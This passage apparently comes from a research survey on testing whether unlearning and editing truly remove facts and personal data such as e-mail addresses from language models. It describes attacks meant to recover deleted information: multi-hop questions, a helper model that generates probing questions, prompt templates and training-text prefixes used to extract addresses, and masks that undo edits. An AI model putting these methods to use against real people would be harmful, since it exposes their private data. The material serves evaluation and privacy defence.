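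To explain the leaks, Shah and colleagues looked at which layers of the model produce each answer. They used PatchScopes, a technique that has a language model put a hidden state into words. For a direct question, the answer appeared mostly in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, the first answer (*The Shining*) appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the second (Stephen King) in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the usual pathway for direct questions and leaves the pathway in the later layers intact.

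This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis. The measurements come from the model before unlearning, so they don't show what unlearning disrupted. A stronger test would repeat them after unlearning and check whether the later pathway still works in the cases that leak. Shah and colleagues call this only a "candidate explanation" in the body of the paper, although they state it more confidently in the abstract.

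### Six ways to combine facts

Most multi-hop tests use simple chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six logical structures, with 500 questions for each in the version of their test drawn from MQuAKE. These examples apply them to Mara Velden:

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | "In which town is Mara Velden's workplace?" |
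| Rule (modus ponens) | "What color is Mara Velden's staff badge?", if the model knows that everyone at Northgate wears green |
| Reversed rule (modus tollens) | "Everyone at Mara Velden's workplace wears a green badge. Person X doesn't. Where does X not work?" |
| Alias (Leibniz's law) | "Where does M. J. Velden work?" |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | "What do Mara Velden and Jonas Reik have in common?" |
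| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | "Of Corbury's three health employers, Mara Velden works at neither the hospital nor the pharmacy. Where does she work?" |

The original models were better at some of these than others, so Qian and colleagues measured the relative loss of accuracy, which they call *forget quality*:

$$\mathrm{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{unlearned model})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{original model})}$$

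A forget quality of 100 percent means the unlearned model gets every question wrong, and zero means its accuracy hasn't changed. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions. After unlearning with task vectors, its forget quality was 59.0 percent, so it still answered about 34 percent of them. The table gives the scores for all six methods on this model, in percent. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, and AS reduces the model's attention to important words in the facts to be forgotten.

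| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Reversed rule | Alias | Shared property | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
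| AS | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 |

With task vectors, forget quality falls from 63.5 percent on chains to 27.6 percent on reversed rules, so a test made only of chains would have missed much of the leakage. Gradient ascent, however, scores higher on reversed rules (88.6 percent) than on direct questions (72.0 percent), and it did so on the other two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, as well. Multi-hop questions are therefore not always the harder test, and which structure leaks most depends on the method.

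Someone who knows the three health employers in Corbury can answer the example elimination question in the table without knowing anything about Mara Velden. If many of the real questions work this way, the low elimination scores for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors partly reflect facts that the models were right to keep.

A negative score means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. AS can't have added new facts about the world to the model, so either the original model must have contained information it wasn't using, or the later answers must have been better guesses. In either case, the original model's accuracy is an imperfect measure of the information it contained. PALU's figures should also be treated with caution, because the paper's text reports a forget quality of 93.0 percent for PALU on this model, which is higher than any of its scores in the table.

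Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers by sampling and by quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. In most cases, they recovered a larger share of the multi-hop answers than of the direct ones.

### Should removal cover inference?

Suppose an edit has removed the link between Mara Velden and Northgate Clinic. The model still contains the facts that she shares an office with Jonas Reik and that he works at the clinic, so anyone who asks for both can infer her employer.

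For Mara Velden, the harm is the same as if the model had named the clinic. Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care about whether people can get the information, not about how they phrase the question. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, build this view into a definition. Let $K$ be the facts that the model knows, $R$ a set of logical rules, and $U$ the facts that unlearning removed. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method has *deeply unlearned* a fact $k$ if

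$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

However, Jonas Reik's employer is a fact about him, and he hasn't asked for its deletion and may want people to be able to find him. There is also no obvious place to stop deleting, since the clinic's staff list, its opening hours and the location of the chess club might all help someone guess where she works. Choi and colleagues say that how many hops to unlearn is an unresolved question, and warn that removing everything connected to a fact could do catastrophic damage.

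Comparing the edited model with a reference model makes the disagreement easier to settle. If the developers decide that the text about the shared office can stay in the training data, the reference model can make the same deduction, so the edited model hasn't failed by allowing it. If they decide to remove the text because it also reveals her employer, the edited model should lose the fact about the shared office too. The middle-step and description cases don't require this decision, because the model needs the deleted association itself to answer them.

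Deep unlearning doesn't require deleting every related fact. To block the deduction about Mara Velden, it's enough to delete her employer and either the shared office or Jonas Reik's employer. Each of these pairs is a *minimal deep unlearning set*, from which nothing can be left out. Wu and colleagues score a method by the share of such a set that it removed, using whichever set gives the best result:

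$$\mathrm{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

An edit that removes only her employer has a recall of 1/2. A second score, accuracy, is the share of the other facts that the model kept.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a deleted fact could still be deduced from related facts, using 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. One fact to be deleted was that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, which follows if her husband is Xavier Ross and Xavier is Wyatt's father. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, from Phi-1.5 to Llama 3 8B, and deleted one fact at a time. The methods removed the fact itself without much damage, but they either left it deducible or lost more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. They worked better on the larger models.

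Family relationships suit this test because one relationship can be inferred from others with near certainty. Most facts about a real person support only probable conclusions. For example, someone who shares an office with Jonas Reik probably works for the same organization, but might not if the building houses several.

### Measuring what a judge can infer

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (a different paper from the one by Reisizadeh's team with the same opening words), designed a test for such probable conclusions. They chose 200 facts that each model knew from YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million facts. After unlearning, they searched for routes of up to three links between the subject and the object of each deleted fact. They asked the model about each link, with "Yes",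 "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. They kept a link if the model answered "Yes" and the entropy was at most 1, the value for an even split between two options. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the links and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the deleted fact. The final score is the average relative drop in this rating, so 1 means nothing supports the fact any longer and 0 means unlearning had no effect.

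Scores were lower when the judge saw the related facts than when it saw only the model's answer about the deleted fact. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for one method that left most nearby facts intact fell from 0.702 to 0.534. The drop was at least 20 percent in most settings and more than 30 percent in over half of them. Wei and colleagues also found that the judge's ratings on 50 facts correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The judge sometimes found routes the students had missed in large sets of links, and sometimes missed routes they had found.

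One deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's entropy on this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, high enough to count as forgotten. But the model still retained the facts that the firm "is known for" Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two, although they don't prove it. An architect may be known for its work with a company without having designed every building the company owns. The score therefore measures how good a guess the remaining facts allow. A reference model that had learned the two supporting facts but not the deleted one might allow an equally good guess.

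Deleting the supporting facts as well can do a lot of damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using two recent models and facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. They looked for a *minimum cut*, the group of facts that breaks every known route to the target when deleted and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. Suppose one route to Northgate Clinic runs through the shared office (confidence 0.6) and Jonas Reik's employer (0.9), and another runs through Mara Velden's supervisor (0.8) and the supervisor's employer (0.7). The minimum cut deletes the shared office and the supervisor's employer, with a total confidence of 1.3, and keeps the other two facts.

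The table gives results for NPO with training on retained facts. The routes score is 1 when every supporting route is broken. The second score in each pair is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts deleted | Gemma 4 31B, routes broken | Gemma 4 31B, nearby facts | Qwen3.5-27B, routes broken | Qwen3.5-27B, nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
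| Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most of the routes with modest side effects. On Gemma, it left many open, while deleting all the supporting facts changed four out of five answers about nearby facts. These are difficult cases, because Wang and colleagues chose the 100 targets with the most supporting routes. Their search also missed some routes, which a cut can't block and a test can't check. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid routes, compared with 2,794 in a graph built from the books themselves.

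### Letting a second model find the questions

An attacker can use another language model to find useful questions. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025), a helper model that still has the deleted fact explains it step by step, and the attacker turns each step into a question. For "Where did Harry Potter study?", this produces questions about his dormitory, his friends and the significance of Platform 9¾. People remove unsuitable questions, and the attacker asks the unlearned model the rest.

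Sinha and colleagues call a leak *direct* if the reply states the deleted fact, *indirect* if it hints at the fact through related information, and *implied* if the fact follows from the reply. For Llama unlearned with a method called Opt-Out, 62.5 percent of the direct questions about Harry Potter succeeded, compared with 35 percent of the implied and 20 percent of the indirect ones. With another method, WHP, the order was reversed, and the rates were 27.5 percent for direct questions, 37.5 percent for implied and 40 percent for indirect. The abstract reports a success rate of 62.5 percent against WHP on Llama, which doesn't match these results.

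The attack suits a data owner better than a stranger, since the helper model has to know the answer already. Such a model is easy to find for Harry Potter, but a stranger probably couldn't find one that knows where Mara Velden works. The scoring also counts leaks too readily. It relies partly on keywords, so a reply that mentions Gryffindor can count as a leak about Hogwarts. Sinha and colleagues gave RMU a failure rate of 100 percent because its replies were incoherent, and their example is a long string of words such as "frog" and "bird". Such a reply shows that the model is badly broken, but it doesn't reveal the removed fact.

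### Weak reasoning and lucky guesses

A model can fail a multi-hop question even though it knows every fact involved. GPT-J could recall all the facts in the MQuAKE chains but answered only 40.5 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 82.9 percent of Qian and colleagues' direct questions but 65.8 percent of their multi-hop ones. As with reworded prompts, testers should therefore keep only the questions the model could answer correctly before the edit.

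That precaution doesn't help if unlearning damages the model's reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma got a perfect score for broken routes after gradient ascent on the target and all its supporting facts, but it scored zero on nearby facts and on a general reasoning test. When Choi and colleagues used gradient ascent without training on retained facts, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell to 10.3 percent for deleted facts, but it also fell to 12.9 percent for retained facts.

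A tester can detect such damage by asking the same kind of question about someone else. If the edited model can no longer give the town where Jonas Reik works, its failure to give the town where Mara Velden works is weak evidence that the edit removed her information. But the fact about his employer is closely related to the fact about hers, so an edit might affect both without harming reasoning in general. Questions about unrelated facts help distinguish this side effect from general damage to reasoning. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), another multi-hop unlearning benchmark, draws its control facts from relations that don't overlap with the deleted one.

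Guessable answers cause the opposite error. Choi and colleagues give the example of a question about which continent the sports team Castres Olympique is based in. The original Llama model placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France, but still gave the right continent, Europe. If the link between the team and France had been deleted, this answer would have looked like a leak. The same could happen with "In which town does Mara Velden work?" if the model knows she lives in Corbury and assumes she works there too.

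Testers can check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *PokeMQA* (2023), a study of knowledge editing, counts a multi-hop answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is also right. This works well when the deleted fact is a middle step, because the intermediate answer is then the private information. A model that replies "She works at Northgate Clinic, which is in Corbury" has leaked her employer, whereas "She lives in Corbury, so probably there" is a guess. But a model can use a fact without writing it down, so testers should also compare how often the edited model and a reference model give the right town.

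### Phone numbers and e-mail addresses

Mara Velden's e-mail address begins with mv4471, so it can hardly be deduced from other facts. If it were a work address made from her first and last names and the clinic's domain, a person or model that knew the pattern could deduce it without ever having seen it.

Middle-step questions are also less useful here. The answer to "Which company provides Mara Velden's e-mail account?" depends on the address, but a model could get it right by guessing a large provider. The answer to "What are the last two digits in her e-mail address?" is harder to guess, but it is part of the address itself.

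It is still useful to test with questions that describe the person instead of naming her. An edit that takes effect only when the prompt contains "Mara Velden" might not stop the model from giving her e-mail address when asked for that of the chair of the Corbury chess club. If the model gives the address, that is clear evidence against the edit, but if it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the original model may have been able to recite the address only after her name.

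The published leak rates offer little guidance for such identifiers. MQuAKE draws on the most heavily linked fifth of the entities in its part of Wikidata, and RWKU covers famous people. Qian and colleagues explicitly exclude memorized private data from their study. Shah and colleagues' method starts by getting the model to list what it knows about a subject, which they note is hard for obscure subjects. If the model has seen Mara Velden's address on only one web page, the graph this method produces for her may contain no usable route to the address.

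## What happens when extraction is repeated on personal data?

E-mail addresses and phone numbers allow a more direct test than questions about employers, because a reply either contains the exact string or it doesn't. Researchers who work with such data usually follow a before-and-after design:

1. Collect personal data from the model's training text, along with the words that came before each item.
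2. Attack the original model and record which items it gives.
3. Edit the model to delete those items.
4. Repeat the attacks on the edited model, and add attacks that differ from the prompts used in the edit.
5. Check that the edited model still works and doesn't leak items that the original didn't.

The second step gives the test a baseline. The design requires access to the training text, so most of these experiments use older open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes. The Pile includes the Enron corpus, which contains about half a million e-mails from some 150 people at the energy company.

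### Reciting a passage and answering about a person

Suppose the clinic's staff page reads "To book physiotherapy, write to Mara Velden at", followed by her address. In a *memorization attack*, the tester gives the model the text that preceded the address in training and checks whether it continues with the address. In an *association attack*, the tester only identifies the person, in words that don't have to appear in the training text.

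Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, took this distinction from earlier work by Huang, Shao and Chang and ran both attacks on GPT-J with 3,238 Enron prompts. For the memorization attacks, they used the last 50, 100 or 200 tokens before each address. For the association attacks, they used four templates, which for Mara Velden would be:

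- "the email address of Mara Velden is"
- "name: Mara Velden, email:"
- "Mara Velden [mailto:"
- the same words as in the third template, after the lines that introduce a forwarded message

With greedy decoding, the unedited model gave 353, 476 and 537 correct addresses for the three lengths of text. The four templates produced only 5, 2, 26 and 68. The last template probably works best because it imitates the headers in the Enron e-mails, so it is partly a memorization attack.

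An edited model that passes a memorization attack no longer outputs an address when prompted with the 200 tokens that precede it in the training data. The attack is useful in an audit because it finds more stored items than the templates do. It is a less realistic way to steal data, since anyone who has those 200 tokens can often read the address too.

A pass on an association attack is closer to what Mara Velden cares about, because a stranger is more likely to know her name than the text of an old web page. But the templates could have extracted at most 101 different addresses from the original GPT-J. The unedited model would also pass on more than 3,100 of the 3,238 prompts, so a pass on those prompts doesn't show whether the edit worked.

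Either attack can also succeed by guessing if an address follows a company's usual pattern, especially when a long passage contains a colleague's address. These experiments didn't include a reference model to show how often this happens.

### Private Association Editing

Private Association Editing (PAE), which Venditti and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is meant to break the link between a person's name and their email address. The editor fills in a short card for each person. An "implicit" card has a prompt such as "The mail address of Mara Velden is", and an "explicit" card has an instruction such as "Generate the email of Mara Velden:". Both replace the real address with the dummy address mail@domain.com.

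The weight change starts from MEMIT's formula. PAE then multiplies the change for each person $i$ by

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i^*-v_i\rVert+\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

where $v_i$ is the old value, $v_i^*$ is the value that produces the dummy, and the bars denote the length of a vector. The factor is always below 1 when the two values differ. If the desired change is as long as the old value, for example, the factor is 1/2. Large changes therefore shrink the most, which is meant to protect the model's other abilities.

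With implicit cards, the number of leaked addresses fell by 51 percent for 50-token passages, 46 percent for 100 tokens and 39 percent for 200 tokens. The paper says that PAE anonymized 60.52 percent of the addresses for 200 tokens, but by its own counts that is the share that still leaked (325 of 537). In the association attacks, leaks fell from 5 to none with the first template, which closely resembles the implicit card, and from 68 to 46 with the last, which resembles it least.

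PAE left more than half of the addresses exposed to the most informed attacker, but it did little damage to the model. Venditti and colleagues measured GPT-J's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Accuracy was 60 percent before the edit, 60.5 percent after PAE with implicit cards and 59.7 percent with explicit ones. They also had the original and edited models continue 300 ordinary texts. The continuations were similar, with average scores of about 86 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. Applying the edit in successive batches of 8 to 480 addresses barely changed the leak rate.

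Two other methods, ordinary fine-tuning and successive edits with the corrected version of ROME, stopped GPT-J from leaking addresses in any attack. Both are useless, because the model's LAMBADA accuracy also fell to zero and it produced strings like "mailmailmail".

The measured reduction in leaks also depends on the decoding method. Venditti and colleagues repeated some attacks with *beam search*, which follows several partial replies at once and returns one that is likely as a whole. Using 50-token passages on the original GPT-J, beam search extracted 346 addresses and greedy decoding extracted 353. After a MEMIT edit, beam search extracted 244 and greedy decoding 203. The edit therefore reduced leaks by 29 percent under beam search and 42 percent under greedy decoding. Venditti and colleagues consider the two methods similar enough to use greedy decoding alone, but this difference suggests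 that the edit sometimes changed only which reply came first.

### Private Memorization Editing

In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt used for the edit. They reasoned that an edit should target the memorized passage because memorization attacks extract far more than association attacks. Their method, PME, takes the 200 tokens that preceded a leaked item and trains the model to respond to them with a dummy such as mail@domain.com.

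PME first searches for a final hidden state $x^*$ that makes the dummy as likely as possible. It then divides the work of producing that state among the feed-forward layers, according to how much each appeared to contribute to the leak:

$$w^l = \frac{p^l}{\sum_j p^j}, \qquad p^l = \frac{x^l\cdot x^L}{\lVert x^L\rVert^2}$$

Here $x^L$ is the final state that produced the real address, and $x^l$ is approximately the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer $l$. The number $p^l$ measures how far this sum points toward $x^L$. If three layers had values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, they would receive 20, 30 and 50 percent of the new state. The target value for layer $l$ is $w^l x^*$, and the key is the vector that enters the layer's second matrix at the last token of the passage. PME then writes the keys and values into the weights with the same kind of formula as MEMIT, but in nearly every layer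 instead of a chosen few.

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested PME on GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They collected 3,333 e-mail addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs from the Pile. URLs can contain login or session details, though not all are personal. They made every edit with 200-token passages, then attacked the models with prompts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens and with association templates, generating one 100-token reply to each prompt by greedy decoding.

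The e-mail results for GPT-J can be compared with those for PAE because the counts before editing are identical in the two studies. PAE and the first MEMIT row used implicit cards. The last column sums the leaks from the four templates, so it may count some addresses more than once.

| Edit | Prompt used for the edit | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | Association attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
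| None | None | 353 | 476 | 537 | 101 |
| MEMIT | Card with name | 203 | 301 | 368 | 62 |
| PAE | Card with name | 173 | 256 | 325 | 58 |
| MEMIT | Training passage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| PME | Training passage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeMem | Training passage | 25 | 33 | 33 | 3 |
| GRACE | Training passage | 313 | 386 | 7 | 101 |

The two MEMIT rows suggest that the prompt used for the edit matters more than the choice between MEMIT and its variants. MEMIT left 368 addresses exposed to the 200-token attack when the edit used name cards, and none when it used training passages. It also did better on the association attacks with training passages, even though name cards seem better suited to those attacks. Other settings may have differed between the two studies, but small adjustments are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

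PME also covers the association attacks, possibly because it gives hundreds of people the same replacement. After so many edits, the model may tend to write mail@domain.com wherever an e-mail address is expected, no matter whose it is. That would protect Mara Velden without removing her address from the model. A tester could look for this by checking whether the model still gives addresses that it should keep, such as a clinic's public contact address. Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all the addresses that leaked with 200 tokens, so they had no such control group.

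### An edit that passes only its own test

GRACE, in the last row of the table, shows what can go wrong when testers repeat only the attack that selected the items. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a component to one layer, which substitutes a stored output when it encounters an edited prompt. With the same 200-token passages used for the edit, leaks fell nearly 99 percent, from 537 to 7, so a tester who ran only that attack would probably approve the model.

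When prompted with only the last 50 tokens of each passage, the model edited with GRACE still leaked 313 of the original 353 addresses. The association attacks extracted exactly as many as before. An attacker could therefore defeat the edit by supplying less text. The 50-token attack isn't very new, since its prompt is the end of the passage that the editor used.

A milder version of the same problem appears in MEMIT's results for URLs. Before the edit, longer passages leaked more than shorter ones in every model. After MEMIT, the order was reversed:

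| Model and data | Original, 50 / 200 tokens | PME, 50 / 200 tokens | MEMIT, 50 / 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, phone numbers | 16 / 34 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, URLs | 53 / 75 | 11 / 16 | 30 / 11 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, phone numbers | 35 / 74 | 0 / 2 | 8 / 3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, URLs | 74 / 106 | 7 / 6 | 35 / 13 |
| GPT-J, phone numbers | 99 / 161 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-J, URLs | 112 / 168 | 2 / 2 | 39 / 16 |

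On GPT-J, an attacker with 50 tokens could extract 39 URLs from the edited model, while one with all 200 could extract only 16. Once an editor has trained on the best-informed attacker's prompt, that attacker may no longer be the most dangerous, contrary to the usual assumption.

PME did well on e-mail addresses in the smaller models too, with at most one leak in any memorization attack. It was weakest on URLs in the smallest model, where 16 of 75 still leaked. The association attacks cannot show whether PME protects phone numbers, because none of the three original models gave a correct number in reply to the templates.

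All of this evidence comes from one greedy reply per prompt, and Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries to later work.

### Side effects and newly exposed items

In a larger test, Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all three kinds of data in GPT-J together. Before editing, the nine memorization attacks extracted 2,179 correct items. This total counts an item once for each length of text with which it leaked. (One summary table gives 2,655, apparently because it counts the 476 e-mail leaks for 100 tokens twice.) The same attacks produced 5 leaks after editing with PME and 20 after editing with MEMIT. The association attacks produced 114 leaks before editing, none after PME and 3 after MEMIT.

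PME had little effect on the model's general abilities. Accuracy stayed at 0.48 on HellaSwag and 0.76 on PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 3.98 to 4.07 on one version of LAMBADA and from 5.96 to 6.48 on another. MEMIT's figures were slightly worse, at 4.24 and 6.59. When continuing ordinary text, the PME model also produced output closer to the original model's than the MEMIT model did. DeMem, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model paraphrase instead of recite, damaged GPT-J more than PME or MEMIT did.

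An edit could also make a model leak items it hadn't leaked before, and a falling total can hide this. If ten old leaks disappear and three new ones appear, the count drops by seven, so testers have to compare the lists item by item. Ruzzetti and colleagues did this for the memorization attacks after the combined edit. The PME model produced between 54 and 74 new items at each length of text, and none was correct. The MEMIT model produced between 376 and 422, of which four were correct with 50 tokens of text, one with 100 and one with 200. The correct items were all URLs.

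This is reassuring, but the check has gaps. "Correct" means that the item followed that passage in the training text, so a reply scored as wrong may still contain another person's real address. The item-by-item comparison also omits the association attacks, where some counts rose. The smallest GPT-Neo model gave no correct addresses for the first template before editing, but nine after DeMem. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, MEMIT raised the number of URLs leaked by one template from three to six. These items might already have leaked in other attacks on the original models, but the counts alone don't show whether they did.

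### Velvet and the missing ten percent

In *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing* (2025), Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues applied PME to Velvet-2B, a model for Italian and English. They searched an Italian part of its training data for e-mail addresses and kept only prompts that made the model give the correct address. This left 83 prompts of 50 tokens, 380 of 100 tokens and 34 of 200 tokens.

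They edited the model separately for each length, 16 prompts at a time, and then ran the same prompts again. They also tried three versions of the statistics that PME uses to preserve old associations, taken from Italian text, English text or both. The last column gives the range across these versions.

| Length of text | Selected prompts | Leaks from original on rerun | Leaks after PME |
|---|---|---|---|
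| 50 tokens | 83 | 75 | 7–9 |
| 100 tokens | 380 | 341 | 12–16 |
| 200 tokens | 34 | 31 | 16–17 |

Xompero and colleagues chose the prompts in this table because they had made the original model leak an address, but when they reran the same model, it leaked only about 90 percent of the addresses. They noticed that how prompts were batched could change the results slightly, even with greedy decoding, so they kept the batches the same before and after the edit. If they had instead compared the edited model's leaks with the number of selected prompts, they would have credited PME with removing the roughly 10 percent of leaks that disappeared without any edit.

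The same error can be much larger with sampled replies. Suppose a model reveals each of 100 addresses in half of its replies to the prompt for that address. Testers who sample one reply per address would find about 50 of them. If they then sampled another reply for each of those 50, only about 25 would appear again, so the leaks would seem to have halved although nobody had changed the model. Testers can avoid this error by running the final attack on the original model as well as the edited one.

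PME performed worse on Velvet's 200-token prompts than on GPT-J's. It left about half of Velvet's addresses exposed, even though the edit used those same prompts. Xompero and colleagues suggest that the small number of addresses may be responsible. With 50- and 100-token prompts, PME reduced exposure by around 90 percent or more, but a GRACE-like edit could achieve that too. The researchers didn't test each edited model with prompts of other lengths or with association attacks, so the successful results show only that the model stopped reciting most addresses after the selected prompts.

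The edits mostly preserved Velvet's general abilities. It scored 53.7 percent on the English version of LAMBADA before editing and 53.9 to 55.1 percent afterwards. On the Italian version, it scored 45.2 percent before editing and close to that after most edits, but only 42.1 percent after one edit that used statistics from English text. Including Italian text in those statistics would evidently help protect a model's Italian.

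### REVS and the rank of a token

PAE and PME both insert a dummy answer. *REVS* instead tries to make the rare tokens in the real answer less likely. In Mara Velden's email address, "mv" and "4471" identify her. The tokens "@" and ".com" occur in millions of addresses, so editing them would do a lot of damage to the model and protect her very little.

In REVS, a *neuron* is one of the key-value pairs in a feed-forward layer. REVS converts a neuron's value into scores for every token in the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does for a hidden state. It selects neurons that are active on the prompt and score the target token highly, lowers that token's rank in each, and converts the result back into weights. It doesn't need a replacement address and changes only a small set of neurons for each item.

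The first version tested GPT-J on e-mail addresses that the model had memorized in its original training, and on invented social security numbers that the researchers had trained it to memorize. The later version, published in July 2025, also tested Llama 3 8B. The evaluation uses both ordinary prompts and the logit-lens attacks described earlier.

The main scores measure rank, not how often the model leaks. For a token in $r$-th place on the model's list, the score with a limit of $k$ is

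$$s_k(r)=\frac{\min(r,k)}{k}$$

With $k = 100$, a token in 5th place scores 0.05, and a token in 100th place or lower scores 1. *Efficacy* is the highest score among an item's target tokens, because an attacker needs all of them to recover the whole string. *Generality* is the same kind of score for prompts the editor didn't use.

On the social security numbers, the first version reported an efficacy of 99.95 out of 100 and a score of 80.17 on unseen prompts. With a score near 80, greedy decoding could leak none of the numbers or a fifth of them. If every number had its best-hidden token in 80th place, the score would be 80 and nothing would leak. The score would also be about 80 if 80 percent of the numbers had a token in 100th place or lower and the other 20 percent, with all their tokens still in first place, leaked. Only the individual ranks, or a count of actual recoveries, can distinguish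 these cases.

Private information may also remain extractable when the score is near 100. Efficacy depends on the best-hidden token, so the others may still rank first. An attacker who knows the format can also ignore every token that doesn't fit it. The middle part of a social security number has two digits, so there are only 100 possible values. If the correct pair ranks 100th overall but the 99 tokens above it are all words, the attacker will guess it first.

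### Real leaks and planted ones

The Enron addresses provide a more realistic but less controlled test than the invented social security numbers. GPT-J learned the addresses in ordinary training, from messy text that its developers never meant it to memorize, so results on them are closer to what would happen with Mara Velden's address. However, an address may occur in hundreds of messages, some with a misspelled name, and nobody knows which of them the model relies on. There is also no ready reference model, since making one would mean training GPT-J again without those e-mails.

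Researchers who plant data know exactly what they added, how often and in which sentences. They can put the same number into several contexts, use one context for the edit and keep the rest for testing, which is much harder with an address that the model happened to memorize. They can also use the model from before planting as a reference, with almost no extra work. A random nine-digit number is practically impossible to guess.

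The drawback of planted data is that the model trains on it late and repeatedly within a short span. The model may store a few invented numbers differently from an address that appeared much earlier in its training data, among billions of other sentences. An edit might remove the planted numbers easily but fail on the address, or the repetition might make the planted numbers harder to remove. High scores on planted numbers are therefore weaker evidence about an address from an old staff page than about the planted numbers themselves, for which they are good evidence.

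## Is the fact gone from the weights, or only suppressed?

Prompts and hidden-state readouts test the edited model without changing its weights. A tester who has the weights can also change them and see whether the deleted answer comes back. If the change contains no information about where Mara Velden works, but the model then names Northgate Clinic more often than a reference model given the same change, the edited weights must still have held the association.

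### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* asks whether a single change can switch off many different edits. The researchers made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts, which gave them 3,000 versions of the edited matrix $\hat W$. They then trained one *binary mask* $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, to work on all of them. The masked matrix is

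$$\hat W \odot K$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so a zero deletes a weight and a one keeps it. Training pushed the mask to make the original answer more likely than the edited one while deleting only about a tenth of the weights. It also penalized the mask for moving the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model.

A mask could overfit to the edits it was trained on, so the researchers tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 different edits. Their main metric, the *reversal success rate*, is the share of edits after which the masked model gives the original answer a higher probability than the edited one. A stricter measure is how often the masked model's most likely next token matches the unedited model's. The table shows both measures, in percent, for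 facts the mask wasn't trained on.

| Model | ROME, original answer preferred | ROME, same top token | MEMIT, original answer preferred | MEMIT, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79 | 72 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 66 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7 percent of the time. The mask's success on edits it was not trained on suggests that ROME and MEMIT edits share a mechanism, which the mask disables, rather than each depending on its own set of weights. The ROME mask also reversed 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama for ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training. When the researchers left the mask in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate of those edits dropped from 98 to 38 percent.

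They looked for the mechanism by measuring how much each layer contributes to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME contributed about 35 times as much as it normally would, and later attention layers then responded far more strongly than usual. The mask removed most of this excess, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. From this they conclude that such edits block a stored fact without changing it, which agrees with the work on superficial editing.

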